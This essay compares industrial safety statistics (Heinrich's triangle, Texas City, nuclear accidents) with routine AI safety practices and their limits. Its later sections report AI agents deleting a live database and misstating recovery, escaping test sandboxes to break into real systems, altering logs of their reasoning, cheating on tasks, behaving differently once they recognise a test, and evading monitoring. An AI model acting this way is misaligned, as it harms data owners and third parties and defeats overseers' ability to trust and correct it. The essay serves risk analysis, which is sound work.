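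Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore tested the theory in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), using records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments. Establishments with more of the less severe incidents were more likely to have a death, which gives the triangle some support. The strength of the link depended on how the researchers defined those incidents and how long a period they considered. Their result suggests that minor injuries can help an inspector find dangerous mines. It doesn't show that preventing those injuries would prevent the deaths, because a badly run mine may have more of both.

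Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They studied the total recordable incident rate, which American companies have used for about 50 years:

recordable rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

The recordable injury rate is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. An injury is generally recordable if it needs more than first aid. Researchers who analyzed 17 years of data covering more than a trillion working hours found no discernible association between this rate and deaths. They also found that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random, which makes most comparisons between companies meaningless. For example, a company with 500 employees and five injuries in a year has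 a rate of 1.0. If its injuries are random, its true long-term rate could plausibly be anything from 0.3 to 2.3.

Both studies could be right. A comparison of 25,000 mines can reveal a link that is too weak to help one company judge its own safety. Deaths are also so rare that chance could hide a real association. If ten in 100,000 workers die each year, a company with 500 employees would average one death every 20 years.

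ENR's *Matthew R Hallowell Civil Engineering Professor Challenges Conventional Wisdom* reports that recordable injury rates in construction had fallen over a decade without a corresponding fall in the death rate. Chance is a less convincing explanation for a whole industry, because about 1,000 American construction workers die at work each year, enough for a large improvement to be visible. Some of the fall in injuries may be due to underreporting, since clients often choose contractors by their recordable injury rate.

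Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, propose a different measure, in which inspectors look for hazards with enough energy to kill, such as a high roof or a live cable, and record whether an adequate control is in place. This is still a routine inspection, but it directly checks the controls meant to prevent deaths.

### The Texas City explosion

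The triangle has another weakness in industries that handle dangerous materials. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle* points out that traditional triangles focus on personal injuries and often treat property damage and pollution as near misses. A flammable gas leak that hurts nobody may then be recorded as a near miss, just like a dropped spanner.

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that makes components for petrol. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. Liquid escaped through a stack open to the air and formed a cloud of vapour. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people working in or near temporary trailers and injuring about 180 others.

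BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel's 2007 report distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions, which usually hurt one person. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials contained through sound design, maintenance and operation. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable.

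Small failures of the relevant kind had occurred before the explosion. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated it, found that the liquid level had been too high in most earlier start-ups of the tower, and that there had been eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same stack. BP had not properly investigated these events, and the injury rate did not include them because they were not injuries.

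Heinrich's idea is therefore partly useful, because small failures can be warning signs of a disaster if they share its causes, as the high liquid levels did. But a campaign to make workers hold the handrail could have reduced injuries every year without making the tower any less likely to overflow.

### Fewer nuclear accidents

Nuclear power lets us compare small and large failures of the same industrial process over several decades. The two main statistical studies have an author in common, Didier Sornette, and both draw on a collection of accidents that Benjamin Sovacool began. They agree that accidents have become less frequent but disagree about what happened to the tail of the distribution, the rare and most severe accidents.

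| | Sornette and colleagues | Wheatley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents and incidents | 99 | 174 |
| Frequency | Lower after Chernobyl (1986) | Lower since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl |
| Sizes after Three Mile Island (1979) | No significant change | Smaller median, heavier tail |
| Sizes after Chernobyl | No significant change | No significant change |
| Tail exponent | About 0.7 | About 0.55 since 1980 |

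Sornette and colleagues describe the fall in incidents after Chernobyl as roughly 70%. Their yearly counts fell by only about 40%, from 3.6 incidents a year between the two disasters to slightly more than two afterwards. The number of reactors was growing, so the fall per reactor would have been larger, which may explain the difference.

They interpret the result as evidence that prevention worked but the measures that come after it fell short. In the cascade model, there were fewer initiating events, but the barriers were no stronger.

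Wheatley and colleagues compared the sizes of nuclear accidents that cost more than $20 million. The median loss fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But large accidents became more prominent, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of all the damage in their database. They suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania, may have suppressed moderate accidents but led to more extreme ones.

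### Does a heavier tail mean more disasters?

If accidents fall by 70% and the distribution of their sizes stays the same, disasters also fall by 70%. So the findings of Sornette and colleagues are good news, even though the tail of that distribution stayed just as heavy.

A heavier tail can cancel that benefit. With a tail exponent of 0.55 and a minimum cost of $20 million, about 3.3% of accidents cost more than $10 billion. Suppose again that accidents became 70% rarer. If the share costing more than $10 billion was also 3.3% before, there would now be 70% fewer accidents of that size. If the share was 1%, there would be about as many as before, and if it was below 1%, there would be more.

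There are too few accidents in the records to tell reliably which of these is true. Wheatley and colleagues' study includes 44 accidents from before 1980. If 1% of accidents exceeded $10 billion, we would expect an average of 0.4 in a set that size, compared with 1.4 if 3.3% did. The study therefore gives reason to worry that disasters did not become rarer, but it does not establish this.

It is also hard to blame the reforms for the heavier tail. All of the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi had started up by 1979, and their builders had chosen the coastal site years earlier. The weakness that the 2011 tsunami exposed was there before the supposed change in safety practices, so the reforms failed to remove it but did not create it.

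### How reliable are the nuclear figures?

Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that operators may have reported more small accidents after Three Mile Island. This could explain the smaller median even if the accidents themselves didn't change. It explains the heavier tail less well, because including more small accidents in the data after 1980 should have made the tail look lighter.

Sovacool and his colleagues searched English-language sources, including newspapers and press releases, for accidents that killed someone or caused at least $50,000 of damage. They included uranium mines and fuel transport as well as reactors. They calculated each accident's cost by adding up property damage, cleanup, evacuation, lost production, fines and legal claims, and counting each death as $6 million. They could easily have missed accidents in secretive countries, and some of the costs depend on political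 choices such as how many people to evacuate.

The figures for the largest accidents are especially uncertain. In the 2015 version of the study, Chernobyl's estimated cost was about a fifth of Fukushima's. In the final version, published in *Risk Analysis* in 2017, Chernobyl's estimated cost was much higher, and the two disasters together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. The earlier version gave a 50% chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and the later one lengthened that period to between 60 and 150 years. The main finding of a very heavy tail did not change.

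The largest accidents may be a separate kind of event, though this is less certain. Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and the 1957 Kyshtym explosion in the Soviet Union form a cluster well above other nuclear accidents in the amount of radiation released. Wheatley and colleagues call such events "dragon kings", meaning extremes that do not fit the distribution of smaller events. Perhaps an accident becomes uncontrollable after a certain point.

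But the test used only 15 accidents, including the four suspected dragon kings. Wheatley and Sornette (2015) warn in *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* that tests of this kind can give badly wrong results if researchers choose the wrong distribution for the ordinary events. Two of the four suspected dragon kings happened before 1980, which fits poorly with the idea that later safety practices produce extreme accidents.

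Sornette and his colleagues have since analysed a broader collection of about 1,250 nuclear events, chosen for their importance to safety, in *Precursors and startling lessons* (2021). Most of the events did little damage, so this kind of database is better suited to finding warnings like those BP missed at Texas City.

### Estimating disasters before they happen

Nuclear engineers supplement accident records with probabilistic safety assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, work out which safety systems would have to fail for it to get worse, and combine the probabilities. For common reactor types, the estimated chance of core damage is usually between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor per year. A large early release of radiation is typically about ten times less likely.

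Sornette and colleagues compared these estimates with history. The world's reactors had operated for 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). Even the most pessimistic estimate implies 1 to 1.5 cases of core damage in that time, but there had been three, or five if each damaged reactor at Fukushima counts separately. This is weak evidence against the estimates, because even if the most pessimistic one were correct, three or more cases would occur by chance 8% to 19% of the time.

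The comparison looks worse for large releases. The estimates imply an expected 0.1 to 0.15 of them, but at least two have occurred, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the estimates were right, the chance of two or more would be about 1% or less. However, the estimates are for light water reactors, and Chernobyl's reactor was a different Soviet design. Without Chernobyl, Fukushima is the only large release, and the chance of at least one is about 10% to 14%.

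Defenders of the method say that critics judge it on something most assessments never attempted. Wheatley and colleagues report that, according to specialists, many assessments cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. Sornette and colleagues, one of whom is a nuclear safety specialist, credit the method with helping engineers build better barriers. An engineer can use it to decide which of two pumps to replace first even if its estimate of the total risk is wrong.

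That is a good defence of the method as a tool for making plants safer, but not of its estimates of total risk. Most assessments considered one reactor at a time in otherwise normal surroundings. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off outside power. Each reactor had spare equipment, but nearly all of it was within reach of the tsunami, which disabled most of the backup generators for several reactors at once.

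## Which AI failures do routine practices reduce?

Most routine practices that engineers recommend for AI are older than modern AI. Software teams have long kept backups and tested new code away from live systems because programmers make mistakes. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, make similar mistakes, often faster and with nobody watching.

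| Practice | Failure it interrupts | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | An agent deletes, sends or buys something it shouldn't | The agent has no password or tool for actions outside its task |
| Separate test environment | A mistake during a trial harms real people or data | The agent works on copies, with no connection to live systems |
| Logging | Nobody notices misbehaviour, or nobody can explain it | The system records each action for later review |
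| Backups | A deletion becomes permanent | Staff restore an earlier copy |
| Staged release | A bad update reaches every user at once | A small group gets the update first while the developer watches |
| Standard tests before release | A known fault returns in a new version | The developer runs the same tests on every version and holds back any that fail |
| Incident reporting | One organisation after another suffers the same failure | The first one affected tells the others what to look for |

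OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for businesses that build products on its models, also recommends having a person review outputs before anyone uses them, making users register, limiting how much text they can enter, and promptly revoking any access key that leaks. Most of these practices take no more effort than those on a cyber hygiene list. Human review is the exception, because an agent can produce far more in a day than a person can read.

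In terms of the cascade model, tests prevent initiating events, permissions and separate environments are barriers, and backups reduce the damage. Permissions work whatever the cause of the failure, whereas tests find only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to test for. For example, an agent without the password to a database can't delete the database, whether the agent is confused, obeying an attacker or pursuing an aim of its own.

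### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing was to change, but the agent deleted the application's live database. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and recovered it.

The missing practice was separating the development database from the live one. The freeze was only an instruction, and nothing stopped the agent from breaking it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of the two databases, better tools for restoring old versions, and a mode in which the agent can plan changes without making them. In a statement quoted by The Stack, he said the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically". That is nearly right, since an agent that can reach only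 a copy can't delete the original. But finished work eventually has to move to the live system, where a faulty change can still do damage.

Backups are what kept this a small incident. They would have been less use to someone who believed the agent and gave up.

### An update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made its replies much too agreeable. They flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published a detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

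OpenAI carried out its routine checks before releasing the update, so an inspector with a checklist would have passed it. The company ran its standard tests, had experts try the model, and gave the update to a small number of users to compare with the old version. The test results were good and the users liked the update. Some of the experts thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it anyway.

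OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, although its published rules for the model discouraged it. The small trial didn't help either, plausibly because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had also added as a reward in training. If people like flattery, this reward produces more of it, which then looks like an improvement in the trial. The trial shared a weakness with the update it was checking, which makes this a small common-cause failure.

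Monitoring the release and being able to reverse it worked much better. The problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. It has since added sycophancy to its tests and said it would treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release. The new test should catch the next sycophantic model but won't catch a fault that nobody has identified yet, and OpenAI acknowledges that its "evals won't catch everything".

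### A change that nobody approved

On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the bot's system prompt without authorisation and bypassed the company's review process.

One xAI employee could change what Grok told millions of users without a second person's approval, so limiting staff permissions mattered more than limiting the model's. xAI promised to enforce review of every change, publish Grok's instructions, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

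xAI had a warning in February 2025, when users discovered that Grok had instructions to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. If xAI had then made sure that nobody could change the instructions without approval, the May incident would have been much harder to cause. But requiring approval doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will spot a bad change. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours after an update that xAI did not describe as unauthorised.

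### Tests that reached real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that its Claude models took on real websites, during tests and in the company's own work. The models submitted forms they should not have and worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company judged the real-world effects minimal.

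On 18 July, a model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a made-up tip. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in October. They called the delay "unacceptable".

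The test lacked several basic precautions. It used the live web instead of copies of pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but "did not rule out form submissions". Any list of forbidden actions can have a gap like this. Allowing the model to read pages but not send anything would have stopped the tip even if nobody had foreseen it. The action was recorded, but nobody acted on the record for ten weeks.

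Anthropic has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with its monitoring. It also built a tool that blocked every reported case in the company's own tests. Blocking those cases is a reasonable minimum, but the designers knew them in advance, so the result is weak evidence that the tool would block a new one.

More serious incidents had come to light that summer. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests, because a testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access, as was then its standard practice.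 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

Anthropic now asks its testing partners for routine hygiene measures: no internet access by default, a configuration check before every evaluation, clear limits in the instructions, and live monitoring that ends a run if the model exceeds those limits. One request, which takes almost no effort to follow, is that testers write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The models in the July incidents had been told they did not have internet access, which was false, and Anthropic thinks this may have led them to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

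Basic isolation is not always enough. In another incident that July, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They escaped through a flaw that nobody had known about, so an inspector would have found the environment properly sealed.

### Do the practices make incidents rarer?

All these judgments rely on hindsight, as do the fault trees that Badva and colleagues drew for 45 computer breaches. Hindsight shows where a practice could have stopped a known failure, but not how many failures the practice stops in general.

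The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sorted 874 of its incidents by type, counting some under more than one. About half involved unreliable models, 31% involved careless or unintended use, including trusting a system too much, and 28% involved malicious use. These figures help in deciding what to test for, but they can't show by themselves whether testing works. That would also require knowing how many AI systems had no incident, and which practices were followed for systems with and without incidents.

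Cybersecurity has much better evidence than AI does on which routine practices reduce failures. A cyber insurer knows how many customers it has, which controls they report and which of them made a claim, so it can compare claim rates between customers with and without a given control. These comparisons have many problems, as the 92% figure for Cyber Essentials shows. Cybersecurity also has a few randomised trials, such as the one on phishing training. The case for most routine AI practices still depends on individual incidents and on the plausible assumption that what works for other software works for AI.

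Anthropic has run one experiment that comes closer. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Some tasks have faults that let a model collect the reward by cheating, so checking them is dull but important quality control. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that its checks had found to be open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor the company's public models behaved as badly.

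This is good evidence that a routine check can reduce severe misbehaviour as well as minor faults. The benefit in practice is probably smaller, because nobody would normally train a model only on faulty tasks. When Anthropic reviewed its environments in spring 2026, it flagged just over 10% of them for problems that included broken tasks and cheating.

AI developers could measure much more than this, because they can record everything an agent does. Anthropic's first search, in July, covered about 141,000 test runs and found three break-ins. If the rate stayed the same, another 141,000 runs would produce three more on average, and would produce none only about 5% of the time. Finding none would therefore be fair evidence that the new safeguards had helped, but not conclusive, because the break-ins came from one partner's tests and were not independent, and later models may behave differently.

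### How far do companies follow them?

Gao and colleagues also surveyed 86 people who build software on existing AI models. They asked how often the developers used each practice, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (as a critical priority). Following security practices scored 3.24, safety testing 3.07, and keeping clear documentation 2.93. Collecting users' feedback about safety scored lowest, at 2.86, and about 13% of respondents never did it. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering model suggests that giving such feedback low priority is a mistake, because user feedback helped reveal the problem. The developers reported their own habits, so the true figures may be lower.

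The companies that build the most capable models also have gaps in their own safety practices. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI. Chan said that models used inside the companies had often had little safety testing, and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to some of the year's incidents, but he did not name one. If he is right, the tests that companies publish before releasing a model may show little about how they used it in the preceding months.

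OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that safeguards were off in the tests that led to break-ins. They had a legitimate reason, because testing whether a model can hack into a computer requires a version that won't refuse to try. But switching off one barrier makes the others more important. Anthropic had mostly checked only a sample of its evaluation records, after the fact, and OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what its agents were doing.

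Testing doesn't explain every lapse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models for work outside their assignments. The route stayed open for several weeks in spring 2026, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. Revoking a leaked key is easy once someone knows about the leak.

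Routine practices can also take a lot of time and staff to keep up. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. The company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month to rebuild its process. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tightened network access and permissions, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Every engineer knows these practices, but a month's delay in a competitive industry is a far greater burden than handwashing.

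### Keeping the evidence of a near miss

Logs and incident reports are useful against severe failures because they preserve evidence of smaller failures with the same causes, like the earlier gas releases at Texas City. They don't stop a failure that is already under way.

In August, while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic noticed some test runs that its July search had missed. They contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says all four happened in tests built by the same partner, with the same mistaken internet connection. Someone who had read the January record at the time could have had the connection closed before a later model, Mythos 5, gained access to real systems in the same way. Because the company had kept its records, it could search about 481 million of them after finding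 the fourth case, and it found nothing else as severe.

Reports help other companies too. Anthropic began its July search because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Without that disclosure, the three break-ins might have gone unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI's *Research and releases* page now lists a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six initial reports. Companies still choose most of what they disclose, which is one argument for outside audits.

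The 481 million records were too many for people to read, so Anthropic used software to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used on the Hugging Face records "super, super unreliable". Manning said the agents in that incident had tried to cover their tracks and alter the records of their reasoning. A log is much better evidence if the agent has no permission to change it.

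## Why might routine practices miss the most severe AI failures?

The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 were small enough for companies to investigate them and repair the damage. A much worse failure might be too rare for tests to find, or might come from an ability no earlier model had, and it might leave no chance to fix anything afterwards.

### Too few tests

Suppose that each use of a model has the same small chance p of causing a certain failure, and that uses are independent. The chance of running n tests without seeing the failure is

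(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If a system has a small probability p of failing each independent test, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is about 5% when np is 3. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three: after n tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At a million uses a day, that would mean 300 failures a day. The true number may well be zero, but the tests can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 3 million tests without a failure, and lowering it to one a year would take about 1.1 billion. A company might accept 300 rude replies a day, but not 300 useful answers to people trying to make a biological weapon.

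The calculation is also optimistic. Ten thousand tests that reword the same 100 questions provide much less information than tests of 10,000 different questions, and a million ordinary questions reveal little about how the system responds to a user who is trying to get around the safeguards.

Most tests record only whether the model failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from a project based mainly at Anthropic, measured how close the model came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so it might refuse a request nearly every time but answer it once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers call the chance that the model answers a request that request's elicitation probability. They estimated it by repeating the request many times or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model was to produce a particular harmful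 sentence.

They then used the most dangerous requests in a small test to predict the most dangerous ones in a much larger set. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, suggests that the highest scores should roughly follow a straight line:

ln(share of requests scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

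The researchers fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extended the line to rarer requests. In an imaginary example, a developer measures the first two rows of this table and forecasts the others.

| Number of requests | Chance that the most dangerous one gets a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 (forecast) |
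| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 (forecast) |

The logarithm of the probability shrinks by a third in each row. A developer who made each of the 1,000 test requests once would almost certainly see no harmful answers, but 100,000 requests would probably include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

The researchers tested the method on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but some were so far off that the average error was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method based on a log-normal distribution was too low 72% of the time.

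Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose to seek power or avoid a shutdown, depending on its instructions. The average error was only about five percentage points. However, the model was answering multiple-choice questions, and it may act differently in real work.

This is a substantial improvement on counting failures, and developers could make it routine. But the researchers checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, while companies handle billions a day. They also assumed that future requests would resemble the test requests, although people looking for a weapon will change their approach if their first requests fail. And they had to know which harmful answers to look for, because nobody can calculate the probability of an answer they haven't thought of. For chlorine gas, one measure was whether the model mentioned bleach.

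### Models that recognise a test

Both the rule of three and these forecasts assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 10,000 tests, only 100 provide information about its behaviour in real use, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 100. If the model recognises every test, running more of them doesn't lower that limit.

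Evidence from OpenAI is somewhat reassuring. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations during real work. All six behaved worse in the tests, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were behaving well only to pass. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its behavior.

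The model's belief about what the test was for did affect the results. Naming the right purpose and naming a wrong one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. So the results reflected the models' guesses about the test as well as their safety, and a future model that guesses better could look safer than it is.

There is some early evidence that a newer model cheats less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts, and in 53% after the researcher added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.2, the same line reduced cheating from 34% to 7%. Relying on the result with the added line would have meant underestimating Fable 5.2's cheating without it by a factor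 of almost five.

peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It also may not contradict the OpenAI result, because the added line hinted at what the test measured. The more worrying detail is that Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of the other tasks in the researcher's benchmark, but sometimes misdescribed its own solutions. Overall it seemed to lie and exploit weak scoring about as much as an earlier model, Opus 5.5.

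Developers can respond by watching what models do outside tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring during training and in real use, along with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use is a good way to find common problems that the tests missed, but it may come too late for a failure that must not happen even once. Limits on a model's permissions avoid this weakness because they hold whether or not the model thinks it is being watched.

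### The same flaw in every copy

Suppose an organisation employs 1,000 clerks, each with a one in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake in any year. It can expect one serious mistake a year. If the clerks' mistakes are independent, it would see ten or more in the same year only about once in ten million years.

Now suppose that it replaces the clerks with 1,000 copies of an AI model that share one flaw, and that each year there is a one in 1,000 chance that something triggers the flaw in all of them. The average is still one mistake a year, but the mistakes come 1,000 at a time, about once every 1,000 years. An inspector who compared ten years of records would probably find about ten mistakes by the clerks and none by the copies, and might conclude that the copies were safer.

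Checks are also weaker when the reviewer shares flaws with the model it reviews. If a model misses one error in 100 and an independent reviewer misses one in 100 of those that remain, only one in 10,000 gets past both. But if the reviewer is a similar model and a tenth of each one's misses come from a flaw they share, more than one error in 1,000 gets through. AI companies already use models to review other models' work, as Anthropic did when it had Claude search records of Claude's own test runs.

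Copies do have an advantage over clerks, because a developer who tests one copy is testing them all and can repair them all at once. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o from all its users in about a day, faster than any employer could correct the habits of 1,000 clerks. A staged release also helps, because it can reveal a shared flaw while only a few people are using the model.

Staged release works only if the flaw appears early and the damage is reversible. If the trigger is a rare event, such as a financial crash, a model could pass through a staged release and years of use before all its copies failed at once. Using different models for the work and the review should help, but it is unclear how much, because AI companies train their models on much of the same text.

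### Failures that nobody has listed

A checklist can only include failures that somebody has seen or imagined. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines the safety frameworks that five leading AI companies had published by early 2025 for this weakness. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

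Collman and colleagues compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A sensible traveller avoids the mines she can detect, tries to get better at detecting them, and allows for the ones she can't yet detect. They say the companies did best with the risks they could detect and had almost no plan for the ones they couldn't. Anthropic's framework, for example, acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous but made no commitments about them, because the company didn't yet understand the risk well enough.

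The petroleum industry counts a risk as known once the company has written it down and either made a plan to reduce it or had a manager formally accept it. Until then it is unknown, even if all the workers talk about it. Companies investigate accidents and near misses partly to turn unknown risks into known ones. AI incident reporting can do the same, but only for risks that have already caused some trouble.

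Collman and colleagues also want companies to publish an estimate of total risk that includes an allowance for what they have missed. This estimate would be largely a guess. Even nuclear engineers, who had far better data, often left disasters like Fukushima out of their estimates. Still, a company that has to publish an estimate can't quietly treat everything it hasn't listed as harmless.

Tests with a danger threshold may give no warning of abilities that appear suddenly. A test shows only the minimum a model can do, because others may get more out of it with better instructions or further training. Companies therefore try to leave a safety margin, which works if abilities grow gradually but gives no warning if one model is well below the threshold and the next is well above it. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher threshold for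 biological risk, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

Lessons from past failures can still help with new models. OpenAI paused internal use of a model designed for long-running tasks after several incidents, and turned the failures it had observed into new tests. It found that improving the model's results on these tests also made its behaviour safer in real use. This is good evidence that tests based on past failures can prevent more than exact repeats. But the model and the work were of the same kind as before, so the result can't show whether the tests would catch a failure that depends on a new ability.

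### No second attempt

Hospitals and airlines improved their routines by seeing what went wrong, changing something and trying again. That method doesn't work for a failure nobody can reverse. If an AI system permanently escaped human control, people might learn which precaution they had needed, but too late to use it.

Starting with smaller, weaker systems helps only if they fail in the same way as the powerful ones. Before the first nuclear test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rely on calculation. Testing progressively larger bombs could not have settled the question, because if there had been a dangerous size, every test below it would have gone well.

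Engineers sometimes build something that works the first time in conditions they can't reproduce. Nobody could rehearse flying NASA's Parker Solar Probe through the sun's outer atmosphere, so the engineers tested its parts against heat, radiation, vibration and vacuum, and compared the measurements with detailed models of how each part should behave. They could do this because they knew what every part was supposed to do and roughly what conditions it would meet.

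AI developers don't have that kind of understanding yet. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any reinforcement learning run for a leading model. But OpenAI doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that nobody designed.

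People can also learn about severe failures from near misses. The break-ins of July 2026 did limited damage and led two companies to change how they run tests. How much people can learn this way depends on whether the worst failures have milder versions that appear first. A model that seizes control because of a confused goal would probably show signs of confusion earlier, but one that waits until nobody can stop it would have a reason to avoid showing any warning signs.

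### Is ordinary engineering enough?

Some researchers who take catastrophic risk seriously think ordinary engineering practice is the right way to deal with it. One is Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who later became the company's head of mission alignment. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* quotes him as writing in March 2021 that "we'll get there" if AI developers adopt the safety practices common in other engineering fields, starting with finding hazards and deciding which matter most. He later called existential risk "real, even if unlikely", and thought a very sudden leap in AI's abilities was extremely unlikely.

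Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of safety engineering. Her paper *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) argues that aviation, nuclear power and medicine became safer by building in redundancy, monitoring continuously and updating their rules as evidence accumulated. She wants the same for AI, including required safety tests and a confidential database of near misses like aviation's. To the objection that today's fixes won't work on a superintelligent system, she replies that safety engineering has always been incremental, as when aircraft inspections became strict through decades of learning from failures.

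She and a colleague, Balint Gyevnar, also reviewed 383 AI safety papers. They found that very few were about extinction and about two-thirds proposed or tested a practical remedy. This shows that AI safety research is much broader than its public image. It isn't evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, since researchers may study ordinary failures just because they are easier to study.

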